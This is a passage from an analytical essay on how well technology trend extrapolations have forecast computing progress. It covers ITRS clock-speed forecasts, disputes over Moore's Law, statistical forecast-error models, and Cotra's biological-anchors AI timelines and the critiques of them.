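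The transistor engineers also stopped projecting ever-higher leakage. The 2001 edition projected that leakage in high-performance transistors would rise a thousandfold over 15 years. By the 2009 edition, they had fixed it at one value for every year, according to *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends* (Allan, 2010).

The last cut, to 4 percent a year, is harder to trace. Sebastian Nickel found this figure in the 2011 edition and reported it in *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online review of the roadmaps. He was unsure how to interpret the new numbers because the committee had also changed its metric, although he thought this should not affect the growth rate. The 2011 chapter on processors still has the 4.7 GHz starting point and growth of "at most" 1.25 times per generation. The two growth rates are compatible, since 4 percent a year is only 1.12 times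 per three-year generation.

At 4 percent growth a year, clock frequency takes nearly 18 years to double. Yudkowsky's series of ever-shorter doublings begins with one of 18 months and adds up to 36 months. If the machine researchers' speed depended on clock frequency alone, the first doubling would take nearly 18 years and the whole series about 35 years. The series could take less time if designers kept raising the number of instructions per cycle, or if the researchers' thinking could spread over more cores.

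### The forecasts for 2016

The 2001 tables end in 2016, so their final forecasts can be compared with chips on sale that year. IBM's z13 mainframe processor had one of the highest clock frequencies, at 5.0 GHz, and its 2012 predecessor had run at 5.5 GHz. For transistor density, the comparison table uses Intel's largest Xeon E5 v4 chip, which has 7.2 billion transistors on 456 square millimetres, and Nvidia's P100, a graphics processor for scientific and AI calculations, which has 15.3 billion on 610 square millimetres.

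| Quantity in 2016 | Forecast | Actual | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, 2001 edition | 28.8 GHz | 5.0 GHz (z13) | 5.8 |
| Clock, 2007 edition | 9.18 GHz | 5.0 GHz (z13) | 1.8 |
| Transistors per mm², both editions | 28.5 million | 15.8 million (Xeon) | 1.8 |
| Transistors per mm², both editions | 28.5 million | 25 million (P100) | 1.1 |
| Transistors per processor, both editions | 8.8 billion | 7.2 billion (Xeon) | 1.2 |

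Intel's fastest desktop processor then on sale reached 4.4 GHz in short bursts, so the two clock forecasts were 6.5 and 2.1 times that speed. In a longer-range forecast, the 2007 edition projected 14.3 GHz for 2022, about 2.5 times the 5.8 GHz that Intel's fastest desktop processor reached that year.

The committee left its density forecast for 2016 unchanged between 2001 and 2007 but cut its clock forecast by two thirds. Feature sizes ran ahead of schedule for a time. In 2007 the committee expected processors to have a half-pitch of 32 nanometres in 2013, and in the 2011 edition of the ITRS it lowered this to 27.

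Between 2001 and 2016, the number of transistors per square millimetre on Intel's processors grew about 80-fold, while the clock frequency of its fastest desktop processor about doubled. By 2016, Moore's Law had been wrong for a decade as a forecast of serial speed, though one could fairly claim that it had held up well as a forecast about transistors.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* brought the clock forecast to a much larger audience. The book came out in 2005, after the stall had begun, and page 61 charts microprocessor clock speed from 1976 to 2016 as one continuous exponential trend. According to the chart's source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic Plot*, the points up to 1999 come from a study of personal computer prices by three economists. Those from 2001 onwards come from the clock table in the ITRS's 2002 update and are an industry committee's figures, most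 of them for years that had not happened yet.

Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Rieber recorded the error nine years later in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), a response to Kurzweil's statement that "every aspect" of information technology was growing exponentially. They noted that clock speeds had fallen far short of the line on page 61, and found that the amount of memory a dollar buys was growing more slowly than before. But computations per dollar were still growing exponentially, and Kurzweil had based his dates for human-level hardware on that measure. The failed chart is therefore weak evidence against those dates, but much stronger evidence against the claim that every measure of computing improves together.

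### Whether the industry foresaw the stall

Some researchers had predicted a slowdown in detail. In *Clock Rate versus IPC*, Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues (2000) simulated a processor similar to the Compaq Alpha 21264, a leading design of the time. They scaled it in steps from a 250-nanometre process to a 35-nanometre one, which the 1999 roadmap projected for 2014, and ran 18 standard test programs on each version. They tried a conservative clock with 16 FO4 delays per cycle, an aggressive one with 8, and the clock projected in the roadmap.

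"Clock Rate versus IPC" concluded that growth in clock frequency would have to fall from about 50 percent a year to between 12 and 17 percent, and that performance would improve by at most 12.5 percent a year. At that rate, processors would become 7.4 times as fast over the 17 years from 1997 to 2014, compared with about 1,720 times as fast at the then-recent rate of 55 percent a year.

Their main reason was that wires do not speed up when they shrink. At a higher clock frequency, a signal covers less of the chip in each cycle, so the processor spends more cycles waiting for data from its own memory. In one set of simulations for 2014, the results were:

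| Clock | Frequency | Instructions per cycle | Billion instructions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 delays | 4.96 GHz | 1.06 | 5.25 |
| 8 delays | 9.92 GHz | 0.63 | 6.23 |
| 1999 roadmap | 13.5 GHz | 0.48 | 6.49 |

Making the clock 2.7 times as fast improved performance by only 24 percent. Agarwal and colleagues also considered the roadmap's 13.5 GHz "likely unrealistic" because it left only 5.9 delays per cycle. They doubted that anyone could build a processor with fewer than eight.

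Agarwal and colleagues' cautious projection of clock speed for 2014 was close, as Intel's fastest desktop processor that year reached 4.4 GHz. A year after their paper, the roadmap's design group adopted the same clock cycle of 16 FO4 delays but still projected 19.3 GHz for 2013. The projections differed because of their assumptions about transistor speed. Agarwal and colleagues assumed that one FO4 delay would take 12.6 picoseconds in 2014, while the roadmap's figures imply 3.2 picoseconds in 2013.

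However, they based their argument on wires and the length of the clock cycle and did not include a limit on power, which is what stopped clock speeds from rising. Even their slower growth rates would have continued through 2014. Other engineers expected no slowdown. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, a book chapter written when the fastest processors ran at slightly above 3 GHz, predicted that they would reach 10 GHz within five years.

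Nickel's review covers leakage, the mechanism that Agarwal and colleagues left out. He found that engineers had long known about it. Dennard and colleagues had described it in 1974. In 1995 Dennard and two co-authors published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004. They explained why the threshold voltage could not keep falling and concluded that leakage would remain fairly manageable until 2004. The 2001 roadmap also discusses leakage at length.

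Engineers could not know which problems they would manage to solve. The insulating layer under the gate had become only a few atoms thick, and electrons were also beginning to leak through it. This leakage was just as easy to foresee, and researchers had been looking for better insulators since the mid-1990s. Intel began selling chips with a new insulator in 2007, but nobody found a comparable fix for the leakage that kept the voltage up.

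Nickel was therefore puzzled that the committee had kept its high projections for so long. He noticed that until 2007, the design group did not include a limit on total power among its reasons why clock frequency could not keep doubling each generation. This somewhat understates what the group had written. Its 2005 list includes the limited heat an affordable package can remove as a reason to avoid very short clock cycles, and the same chapter has the warning about packages. But the group did not add a power limit to the model that produced the clock figures until 2007, which supports his main point.

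He wrote to some industry insiders to ask whether the earlier editions had failed to predict the breakdown, or whether the committee had set ambitious targets and held on to them "before admitting defeat became inevitable". Most who replied explained the physics. Only Robert Dennard addressed the question. Dennard wrote that he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", but that predicting the future was difficult and "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." He added that Texas Instruments had quit too early.

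Dennard's reply suggests why a committee might reasonably have kept a figure it doubted. Engineers had overcome many earlier obstacles that looked final. Suppliers that prepared for faster transistors that never came would waste some research money, but those that didn't prepare could lose their business if a competitor succeeded. Nickel similarly argued that a sensible bet depends on payoffs as well as probabilities. On this reading, 28.8 GHz was a missed industry goal that the committee had never claimed was likely to be met.

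This is convincing for the transistor figures. The roadmap's transistor projections were "driven by meeting key targets" for performance and leakage, according to Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008). The engineers chose a rate of improvement, then worked out what kind of transistor would deliver it. They kept the 17 percent target in 2007, when the design group gave up on matching that rate in clock speed.

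It is less convincing for the clock figures, especially those of 2005. By then Intel, the largest processor maker, had dropped its 4 GHz processor and was selling chips with two cores, so it was no longer pursuing the target. Other working groups also used the clock figures to set requirements for wiring, transistors and testing, which gave the committee a practical reason to keep the figures realistic. When the design group finally cut the growth rate, about three years into the slowdown, one reason it gave was "recent on-chip frequency slowing trends".

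## How accurate extrapolated technology trends have been

The roadmaps' forecasts were poor for clock frequency and fairly good for transistor density, but two series from one industry are weak evidence of how far to trust extrapolated trends in general. Judging that requires data on many technologies from many starting dates, as well as agreement on what each trend was. People disagreed about what trend Moore's Law described even before clock speeds stalled.

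### Whether there was one law to test

Ilkka Tuomi claimed in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that nobody could date the end of Moore's Law because it had never been true. He began with Intel's transistor counts. The first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. Doubling every 18 months from the 4004 would have given about 1.5 billion by 2000. Doubling every two years would have given 52 million, only 24 percent more than the Pentium 4 had.

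Transistor counts grew unevenly between those two chips. Tuomi fitted separate trends to every processor Intel listed and found a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 of the mid-1980s, and 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The counts then jumped, mostly because Intel moved fast memory from separate chips onto the processor. One 1998 Celeron had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a few months later had 19 million.

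Over the whole 29 years, Intel's transistor counts doubled every 24.5 months on average, almost exactly the two-year rate Moore gave in 1975. The rate was less accurate for individual years. Extrapolating from it gives 18 million transistors for 1997, but that year's Pentium II had 7.5 million.

Moore also changed what he was counting. His 1965 forecast covered the chips with the lowest cost per component. By 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips on sale, and by 1979 he described the line as a limit, which most of Intel's chips fell below by a factor of 10 to 1,000. His chart has no points between 1965 and 1968 because no chip from those years came near the line. In 1977 Robert Noyce, who co-founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the chart for a much wider readership without that explanation, so the growth looked unbroken.

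Whether Moore's 1965 forecast of 65,000 components on a chip by 1975 succeeded depends on which chip is counted. The memory chip Moore used for 1975 stored 16,384 bits, and Tuomi notes that Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components but did his calculations as if it had 64,000. Intel's 8080 processor had 4,500 transistors. With so many chips to choose from, and doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months all in use, it was easy to find a version of the law that fitted the data.

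Tuomi also rejected the claim that the price of computing halves every 18 months. Economists estimate this price by working out what buyers pay for each feature of a computer, such as its speed or memory, and then calculating what a machine with fixed features would cost each year. Tuomi used one set of these estimates for desktop computers, but he converted them to halving times incorrectly.

| Period | Fall in price per year | Halving time according to Tuomi | Halving time, recalculated |
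|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Early 1990s | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Late 1990s | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |

If a price falls by 41 percent, the same money buys 1/0.59, or 1.69, times as much. Tuomi's halving times match a calculation in which it buys only 1.41 times as much. Correcting this removes his evidence that prices never halved in 18 months, since by the late 1990s they were halving faster than that. But it strengthens his main point, that no single exponential fits, because the halving time now shrinks from 42 months to 16 instead of from 50 to 24. It also gives some support to Kurzweil's claim that progress was speeding up.

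The estimates are also uncertain. Another economist, Ariel Pakes, estimated that personal computer prices fell by only 17 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, or by half every 45 months.

In a reply quoted by Muehlhauser and Rieber, Kurzweil said that if Tuomi were right, the quarter-MIPS machine he used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars, and the 1,000-MIPS machine he had recently bought for $2,000 "never really existed". If "several million" means 2 million to 10 million, MIPS per dollar had grown by a factor of 4 million to 20 million in about 36 years, doubling every 18 to 20 months before adjusting for inflation.

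Tuomi had not denied this growth. Muehlhauser and Rieber think he used "exponential" to mean growth at a constant percentage rate, while Kurzweil used it more loosely, allowing the rate to vary. Comparing two machines gives an average rate but cannot show whether the rate was constant, which was what Tuomi disputed.

### Growth that was faster than exponential

A statistical test can assess whether the rate was constant if the record is long enough. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) used data that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had published in 2006. The six data series cover information stored in a given volume, the capacity of communication cables, calculations per second, and each of these three per dollar. Five go back to the nineteenth century, with punch cards, early cables and mechanical calculators. The series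 include only record-breaking machines, so they show the best performance available at each date.

Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, which assumes exponential growth. Nagy and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here *y* is performance, *t* is time, and α and β set the level and pace of growth. The shape depends on λ. As λ approaches zero the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is positive, growth is slower than exponential, and if λ is negative, it is faster. Differentiating the curve gives its growth rule:

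dy/dt = β × y^(1 − λ)

This is Moravec's equation for machines that design faster machines, with 1 − λ as his exponent *p*, so the curve reaches infinity at a definite date if λ is negative. Until then, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year, 0.693 times the size of λ. If λ were −0.05 and the doubling time were now 24 months, the doubling time would fall by about 4 months per decade and reach zero in 58 years.

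Neighbouring records tend to lie on the same side of a fitted curve, so they are less informative than independent observations. Nagy and colleagues accounted for this by allowing errors close together in time to be correlated. They still found that λ was significantly negative in all six series, and so rejected the plain exponential for each. The dates at which the curves reach infinity were too uncertain to be meaningful.

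Other curves fitted the data about as well, so a negative λ is not evidence that computers were already speeding up their own design. One joined two exponentials at a break, with faster growth after it. On a score that penalizes extra parameters, it beat the curve above in five of the six series, while Kurzweil's double exponential did worse than the curve above in four. All the differences were too small to show which curve was best, although the curves diverge greatly when extended a few decades. Nagy and colleagues thought the curve with a break would probably forecast poorly, because if one break is allowed, there is no reason to rule out another.

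They also warned that a curve chosen for its fit to old data may fail on new data. Kurzweil's curve is a good example. His formula gives 2.5 × 10^9 calculations per second per $1,000 in 2000, and three ways of extending that value to 2023 give very different results:

| Growth after 2000 | Forecast for 2023 | Forecast divided by the RTX 4090's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's double exponential | 10^16 | 120 |
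| Constant doubling time of 14.5 months, its value in 2000 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 17 |
| Constant doubling time of 18 months | 1.0 × 10^14 | 1.2 |

The comparison uses ordinary arithmetic, which is unfavourable to Kurzweil for the reasons given earlier. Nobody in 2000 could have known that a doubling time of 18 months would turn out to be the most accurate. Still, most of his error came from extrapolating too high a growth rate, and a further factor of seven came from assuming that growth would accelerate.

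### Testing forecasts from past dates

A hindcast is a better test of a forecasting method than goodness of fit. The researcher picks a past year, makes a forecast using only the data available then, and compares it with what happened. Repeating this for every possible starting year and many technologies produces thousands of forecast errors.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this with the cost and production of 62 technologies. They compared six rules. One was a generalized Moore's Law, in which the cost of any technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was a rule that the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, in which cost depends on how many units manufacturers have made so far:

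cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−w)

If *w* is 0.32, for example, every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 percent. The other rules used the scale of current production, or combined scale, experience and time.

Wright's rule forecast best, though not by much. The later paper *Technological knowledge progress* quotes the finding that most of the methods were "quite similar in their performance". Wright's rule and Moore's law performed similarly because they give the same forecast when cumulative production grows by a constant percentage each year. Under both rules, cost then also falls by a constant percentage each year. When *Technological knowledge progress* applied the same rules to whole developing economies, the results were mixed, so the rules may not extend far beyond individual products.

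Wright's rule and the calendar rule give different predictions only when production stops growing at a steady rate. If manufacturers suddenly made ten times as many chips, Wright's rule would predict that costs would fall faster, while the calendar rule would predict that they would keep falling at the same rate. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil disagreed in a very similar way about whether computing speed doubles after a fixed time or after a fixed amount of engineering. Data from a period of steady growth cannot settle either question, and both matter most when growth is no longer steady.

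### How the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), calculated how large the errors of forecasts that extrapolate cost trends should be, and tested the result on 53 technologies. They modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by the same average amount, the drift, plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. Fitting a straight line through the whole record instead assumes that costs will return to the line.

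Suppose a forecaster has *m* years of changes to learn from and wants to look τ years ahead. The random shocks have a standard deviation of *K*. Two errors combine:

- The future shocks accumulate. Independent shocks add their variances, so after τ years these come to K² × τ.
- The estimate of the drift is slightly wrong, because it is an average of only *m* noisy changes. Its variance is K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the estimate by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ², giving K² × τ²/m.

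The standard error of the forecast, in logarithms, is therefore:

error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

For short horizons the first term dominates, and the error grows with the square root of τ. When the horizon is longer than the historical record, the second term is larger, and the error grows almost in proportion to τ. The table shows the error for a technology whose price typically departs from its trend by about 30 percent in a single year (*K* = 0.3). In 95 percent of cases, the actual price should be within the listed factor of the forecast, above or below.

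| Length of record | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 | 14 | 95 |
| 20 years | 4.4 | 10 | 41 |
| 40 years | 4 | 8 | 25 |

A longer record helps most with distant forecasts, but future shocks would still cause errors even if the drift were estimated perfectly. Farmer and Lafond found in their hindcasts that errors from very different technologies followed the same distribution once scaled for each technology's volatility and the forecast horizon. They also had to allow for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, which make the errors somewhat larger than if each year's shock were independent.

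Suppose a forecaster in 1996 wanted to predict the price of microprocessor performance in 2006. According to price indexes that Tuomi cites, quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by an average of 35 percent a year over the 11 years from 1985 to 1996. They fell 12 percent in 1988 and 66 percent in 1995. If those were the smallest and largest yearly falls, *K* was about 0.3, since the highest and lowest of 11 random draws are on average roughly 3.2 standard deviations apart.

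Performance that cost $1,000 in 1996 should cost:

$1,000 × 0.65^10 = about $13

The standard error is:

0.3 × √(10 + 10²/11) = 1.31

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the forecast, or 2.57 in the natural log of price. In ordinary prices this is a factor of e^2.57, or 13, so the forecast is $13 with an interval from about $1 to $175. The interval should be even wider, because *K* is a rough estimate from 11 years of data.

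Halving every 18 months would give a price of $10 in 2006, and halving every two years would give $31, both well inside the interval. The 11 years of data are compatible with any average halving time from about 14 to 33 months. With this much scatter, distinguishing 18 months from 24 would take about 26 years of data. Much of the argument over the "true" doubling time was therefore about a difference too small to detect in the price data.

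Prices that fall 35 percent a year drop by a factor of 13 in six years, so the interval means that a price expected in 2006 could arrive about six years earlier or later. That error is fairly small for estimating the decade in which a machine will match a brain. When prices fall steeply and the trend continues, it is easier to forecast when they will reach a given level than what they will be in a given year.

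### Memory and disk drives

The prices of memory and disks ought to move with the price of processors, since similar companies make them for the same customers. But the trends slowed at different times. Muehlhauser and Rieber compared several of them:

| Quantity | When the growth slowed |
|---|---|
| SRAM (the fast memory inside processors) per dollar | About 1990 |
| DRAM (a computer's main memory), capacity per chip | 1998, then again in 2006 |
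| Clock frequency | 2004 |
| Hard disk capacity per dollar | 2011 |
| Computations per dollar | No slowdown by 2014 |

For 20 years, DRAM makers had quadrupled chip capacity every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months. From 1998 to 2006 capacity doubled every two years, and from 2006 to 2010 it doubled only once. Extending the old trend from 1998 would have predicted a 256-fold increase by 2010, but the actual increase was 32-fold.

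Floods, not a physical limit, broke the trend in disk prices. In October 2011 they destroyed several disk drive factories in Thailand, and the price of disk storage rose after falling exponentially for about 30 years. This hurt companies that had set their prices on the assumption that storage would keep getting cheaper. When Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote more than two years later, disk prices had still not returned to the old trend line, as one would expect if they followed a random walk.

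Disk prices have fallen slowly since then, from roughly $45 a terabyte in 2013 to roughly $15 in mid-2025, or about 9 percent a year. DRAM prices also fell slowly for most of that time, but retail prices more than doubled in the last months of 2025 because manufacturers were switching production to the memory that AI chips use. The resulting shortage continued into 2026. More demand for computing had made one of its components more expensive, at least for a while, which is the opposite of what Wright's rule predicts over the long run.

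In their forecasts of human-level hardware, Moravec and Bostrom both assumed that memory would keep pace with speed, but in cheap machines it did not. A forecast that needs several quantities to grow together depends on every one of those trends holding, so the accuracy of the most predictable trend is a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole forecast.

### Trends and engineering knowledge

All the intervals above assume that the drift stays the same and only the yearly shocks vary. That assumption failed for clock frequency. Intel's 8086 processor ran at 5 MHz in 1978, and its fastest desktop processor ran at 2 GHz in 2001, which is growth of 30 percent a year. Extending that rate to 2014 gives 59 GHz, but the actual figure was 4.4 GHz. With a *K* of 0.2, the bottom of the 95 percent interval would have been 10 GHz. *K* would have to be nearly 0.3 for the interval to include 4.4 GHz.

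Clock speed seems to be a case for the inside view, which means forecasting from a detailed understanding of how something works. The trend had held for decades, but a forecaster who understood leakage and heat had information that couldn't be found in the clock-speed data.

The ITRS was an inside view, produced by hundreds of engineers, but its clock speed forecast also failed. The 2001 edition implies about 22 GHz for 2014, which is 5 times too high, while extending the past trend gave a figure 13 times too high. For feature size, extending the recent trend was more accurate than the experts' forecasts for several editions.

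Agarwal and colleagues' inside-view forecast was much more accurate than the industry's official table, but an outsider in 2001 had little reason to prefer a single simulation study. Some of their accuracy was probably luck, because they had left out the limit on power.

Engineering knowledge was more useful for identifying which part of a trend was about to end. The roadmap's design group knew that half of the past growth in clock frequency, on a logarithmic scale, had come from reducing the number of gate delays in each clock cycle, and that this would soon end. Removing that half from the historical trend cuts the growth to about 14 percent a year and the forecast for 2014 to 11 GHz. Adding back the final reduction the group still expected, from 26 gate delays to 16, raises the forecast to 18 GHz. Both figures are more accurate than the plain trend or the roadmap's forecast, and calculating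 them requires no new research.

Both are still much too high, because they assume that transistors would keep getting faster at the old rate without overheating, which nobody in 2001 could be sure of. Clocks might reach 10 or 20 GHz if engineers found a way around leakage, but would otherwise stop near their existing speed. A sensible forecast would have given some probability to each outcome and very little to the values in between, but the roadmap's format allowed only one number per year.

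## From transistor roadmaps to the price and quantity of AI compute, 2015 to 2026

The ITRS committee published its last roadmap in 2016. By then its tables had little bearing on AI forecasts, and over the next few years forecasters turned to the amount of computation developers use to train an AI system. The field calls both this computation and the hardware that performs it "compute". The amount used in training depends on how many operations a dollar buys and how much developers spend.

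### The last ITRS and its successor

The final edition of the semiconductor roadmap, dated 2015, suggested that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because making them smaller would no longer be economical, according to MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016). Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reports that manufacturers could probably still fit more transistors on a chip by stacking them in layers. Only two years before the final edition, the roadmap committee had expected the transistor's gate to keep getting shorter, according to Semiconductor Digest, which dates the halt to 2020.

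The edition was less consistent than the headlines. Its chapter on shrinking, ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2.0, 2015 Edition, More Moore* (2015), still refers to gates shorter than 10 nanometres in its list of problems for 2023 to 2030. The writers may have carried this over from an earlier edition. They also kept ambitious targets for each new generation, which they expected every two to three years:

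- a maximum clock frequency more than 30 percent higher for the same energy
- more than 50 percent less energy per switching event at a given performance
- more than 50 percent less area
- a wafer that costs at most 25 percent more, so that each chip costs 35 to 40 percent less

The cost target follows from the area target, since half the area at 1.25 times the price per wafer comes to 0.625 times the old cost. The energy target was harder to meet. A phone's battery allows about the same power in every generation, while the number of logic gates on its chip doubles. If energy per switch fell by only 30 percent, the same power could run 71 percent of the gates at once after one generation and 36 percent after three. According to the chapter, voltage was not falling fast enough to avoid such a limit.

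The ITRS ended mainly because companies lost interest. By 2015 only a few were still developing the most advanced manufacturing processes. Each had its own secret roadmap and, as Semiconductor Digest puts it, little motivation to compare directions with competitors. Vice's *Moore's Law Gets an Expiration Date* adds that buyers such as Apple and Qualcomm increasingly decided what chips had to do and did not want to discuss their needs in a committee. The roadmap had been most useful when many companies needed a common date to work towards.

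The committee had begun to reorganize the roadmap in December 2012. In May 2016 the work moved to the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). According to IEEE's *What is the IRDS*, the first edition came out in 2017 and kept the 15-year horizon. The newest edition listed in IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* is the 2025 Update. The last full edition, IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024), includes a two-part tutorial on joining several chips in one package, with a focus on AI.

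Successive forecasts put the end of shrinking later, but for different dimensions. One of the first IRDS white papers forecast that smaller dimensions would keep reducing the cost of a chip until 2024 and that gate length would settle at around 12 nanometres, according to Design And Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*. The 2020 IRDS forecast that lines and spaces would reach their limit at the end of the decade. In 2026 the Belgian research centre imec expected the distance between neighbouring gates to stop shrinking in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Because a gate can stop getting shorter while the space around it still shrinks, the later forecasts do not show that the earlier ones were wrong.

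Transistor density kept rising, but it took longer than two years to double. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 had 25 million transistors per square millimetre. Its H100 of 2022 had 98 million (80 billion on 814 square millimetres), so density doubled about every three years. Nvidia then joined two pieces of silicon in one package to make the B200, which has 208 billion transistors. If the whole package counts as one chip, the number of transistors on Nvidia's largest AI chip doubled every 2.1 years from 2016 to 2024, and Moore's Law still held. The number on a single piece of silicon doubled every 2.9 years.

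### What a node name measures

A forecaster who measured this progress by the names of technology generations would have overestimated it. The roadmaps named a generation after its half-pitch, but manufacturers had begun averaging that with the shorter gate length. In the IRDS account, summarized by Frazzoli (2020) in *Semiconductor industry now “barely in the 18 nm generation” according to IEEE*, some manufacturers then used the gate length alone, and finally they just multiplied the previous name by 0.7. Starting from 22, that rule gives about 15, 11, 7.5 and 5, close to the names manufacturers chose, which were 14, 10, 7 and 5.

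One "22 nm" process had no main dimension of 22 nanometres. Its gates were 26 nanometres long, its half-pitch was 40 nanometres and its fins (the raised strips of silicon that carry the current) were 8 nanometres wide, according to 3D InCites' *IFTLE 462 If Not a Node Then What* (2020). The most advanced "5 nm" chips of 2020 had a wire spacing of 36 nanometres, so the IRDS assigned them to the 18-nanometre generation.

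Density varies with the inverse square of length. If the node names were actual lengths, the step from "22 nm" to "5 nm" would have multiplied density by (22/5)², or 19. The half-pitches give a factor of (40/18)², or 4.9. The true gain was between the two, because designers also found ways to build the same circuit from fewer wires and fins.

The node names also make the end of Moore's Law look nearer than it is. H.-S. Philip Wong, a Stanford engineer quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*, complained that other researchers believed progress in transistors was over. According to the IRDS, Moore's Law would remain valid for another ten years when measured by real dimensions, since half-pitch could still fall from 18 nanometres to 7 or 8. That reduction alone would raise density almost sixfold, doubling it every four years. To increase density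 faster, manufacturers would need to stack transistors or pack them more cleverly.

### Cotra's forecast of 2020

While the roadmap was changing hands, the funder Open Philanthropy was deciding how seriously to take forecasts based on hardware. In a 2016 review for the organization, Muehlhauser was inclined to give "very little weight" to the method that Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil had used. This was because estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude, most AI scientists he had spoken to thought software was the bottleneck, and he saw no clear way to extrapolate progress in algorithms.

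Four years later Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, returned to the method in a long draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her main change from Moravec and Kurzweil was to estimate the compute needed to *train* such a system. She based this estimate on the algorithms of 2020 and modelled their improvement separately.

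Biology gave her several reference points, or anchors. If a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, it performs 10^24 in the billion seconds (32 years) it takes to become an experienced adult. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10^41. She gave the first anchor a weight of 5 percent and the second 10 percent. About two thirds of the weight went to three versions of an intermediate estimate, for a neural network that needs about as much compute to run as a brain:

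training compute = compute per second of experience × seconds per training example × number of examples

She estimated the number of examples from the observed tendency of larger networks to need more data. The seconds per example depend on how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it acted well. Predicting the next word takes about a second, so learning from day-long projects would require 86,400 times as much compute. Her three versions covered short, medium and long examples, and the middle of her combined distribution was around 10^35 FLOP.

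She then forecast when a developer could afford this much. She assumed that:

- a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and this would double every 2.5 years before eventually levelling off
- the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and this would double every two years up to 1 percent of US GDP
- better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit

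A simplified version, with algorithms that halve the requirement every three years, shows how the pieces combine:

| | 2025 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion | about $500 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^20 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^32 |
| Saving from better algorithms since 2020 | 3 times | 1,000 times |
| Equivalent with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | 10^27 | 2 × 10^35 |

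The last row passes 10^35 shortly before 2050, and Cotra's own median was about 2052. Between 2025 and 2050, cheaper hardware multiplies training compute by 1,000 and higher spending multiplies it by 500, so a forecast for chips alone would have missed almost half of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply

Yudkowsky attacked the method in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that a brain and an AI system use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. People had been making such estimates since Moravec, and Yudkowsky thought they had never worked.

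He also objected to treating algorithmic progress as a smooth curve. He thought that nobody in 2021 knew how to build such a system with any practical amount of compute, and that the amount necessary would depend on what method someone discovered. A halving every two or three years describes improvement at a known task, such as recognizing images, and may be a poor guide to progress on a task that nobody can yet do. Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra's median.

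Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that the method was better at setting bounds than at picking a year. Training lets developers use compute to search for a good system by trial and error, without knowing in advance how it will work. If that search needs no more compute than Cotra estimated, her dates are closer to the latest plausible ones than to the earliest. A new discovery would then make the date earlier, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's expectation.

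This reply seems right about Cotra's higher anchors, but it assumes that the search would work at all, which was part of the dispute. It also gives up on a most likely date, which was much of what readers wanted from the report. Nobody can check the estimate of 10^35 FLOP until someone builds transformative AI. The lowest anchor in its simplest form, the brain's lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP, was not enough. OpenAI used an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, 20 times as much. Cotra had expected that machines would probably need much more than the brain's total.

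Her other inputs are easier to check. Multiplying her assumptions gives a largest training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The research organization Epoch AI, which collects data on AI systems and hardware, has estimated about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which xAI released that July. But Cotra's growth rate after 2025 was low. Hardware that doubles every 2.5 years and spending that doubles every two give:

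1.32 × 1.41 = 1.87 times as much training compute each year

Developers had been increasing training compute about fivefold a year. Measured progress in language-model algorithms was also faster than Cotra had assumed, with the compute needed for a given performance halving about every eight months. In 2022 she moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040.

### What a dollar of AI chips buys

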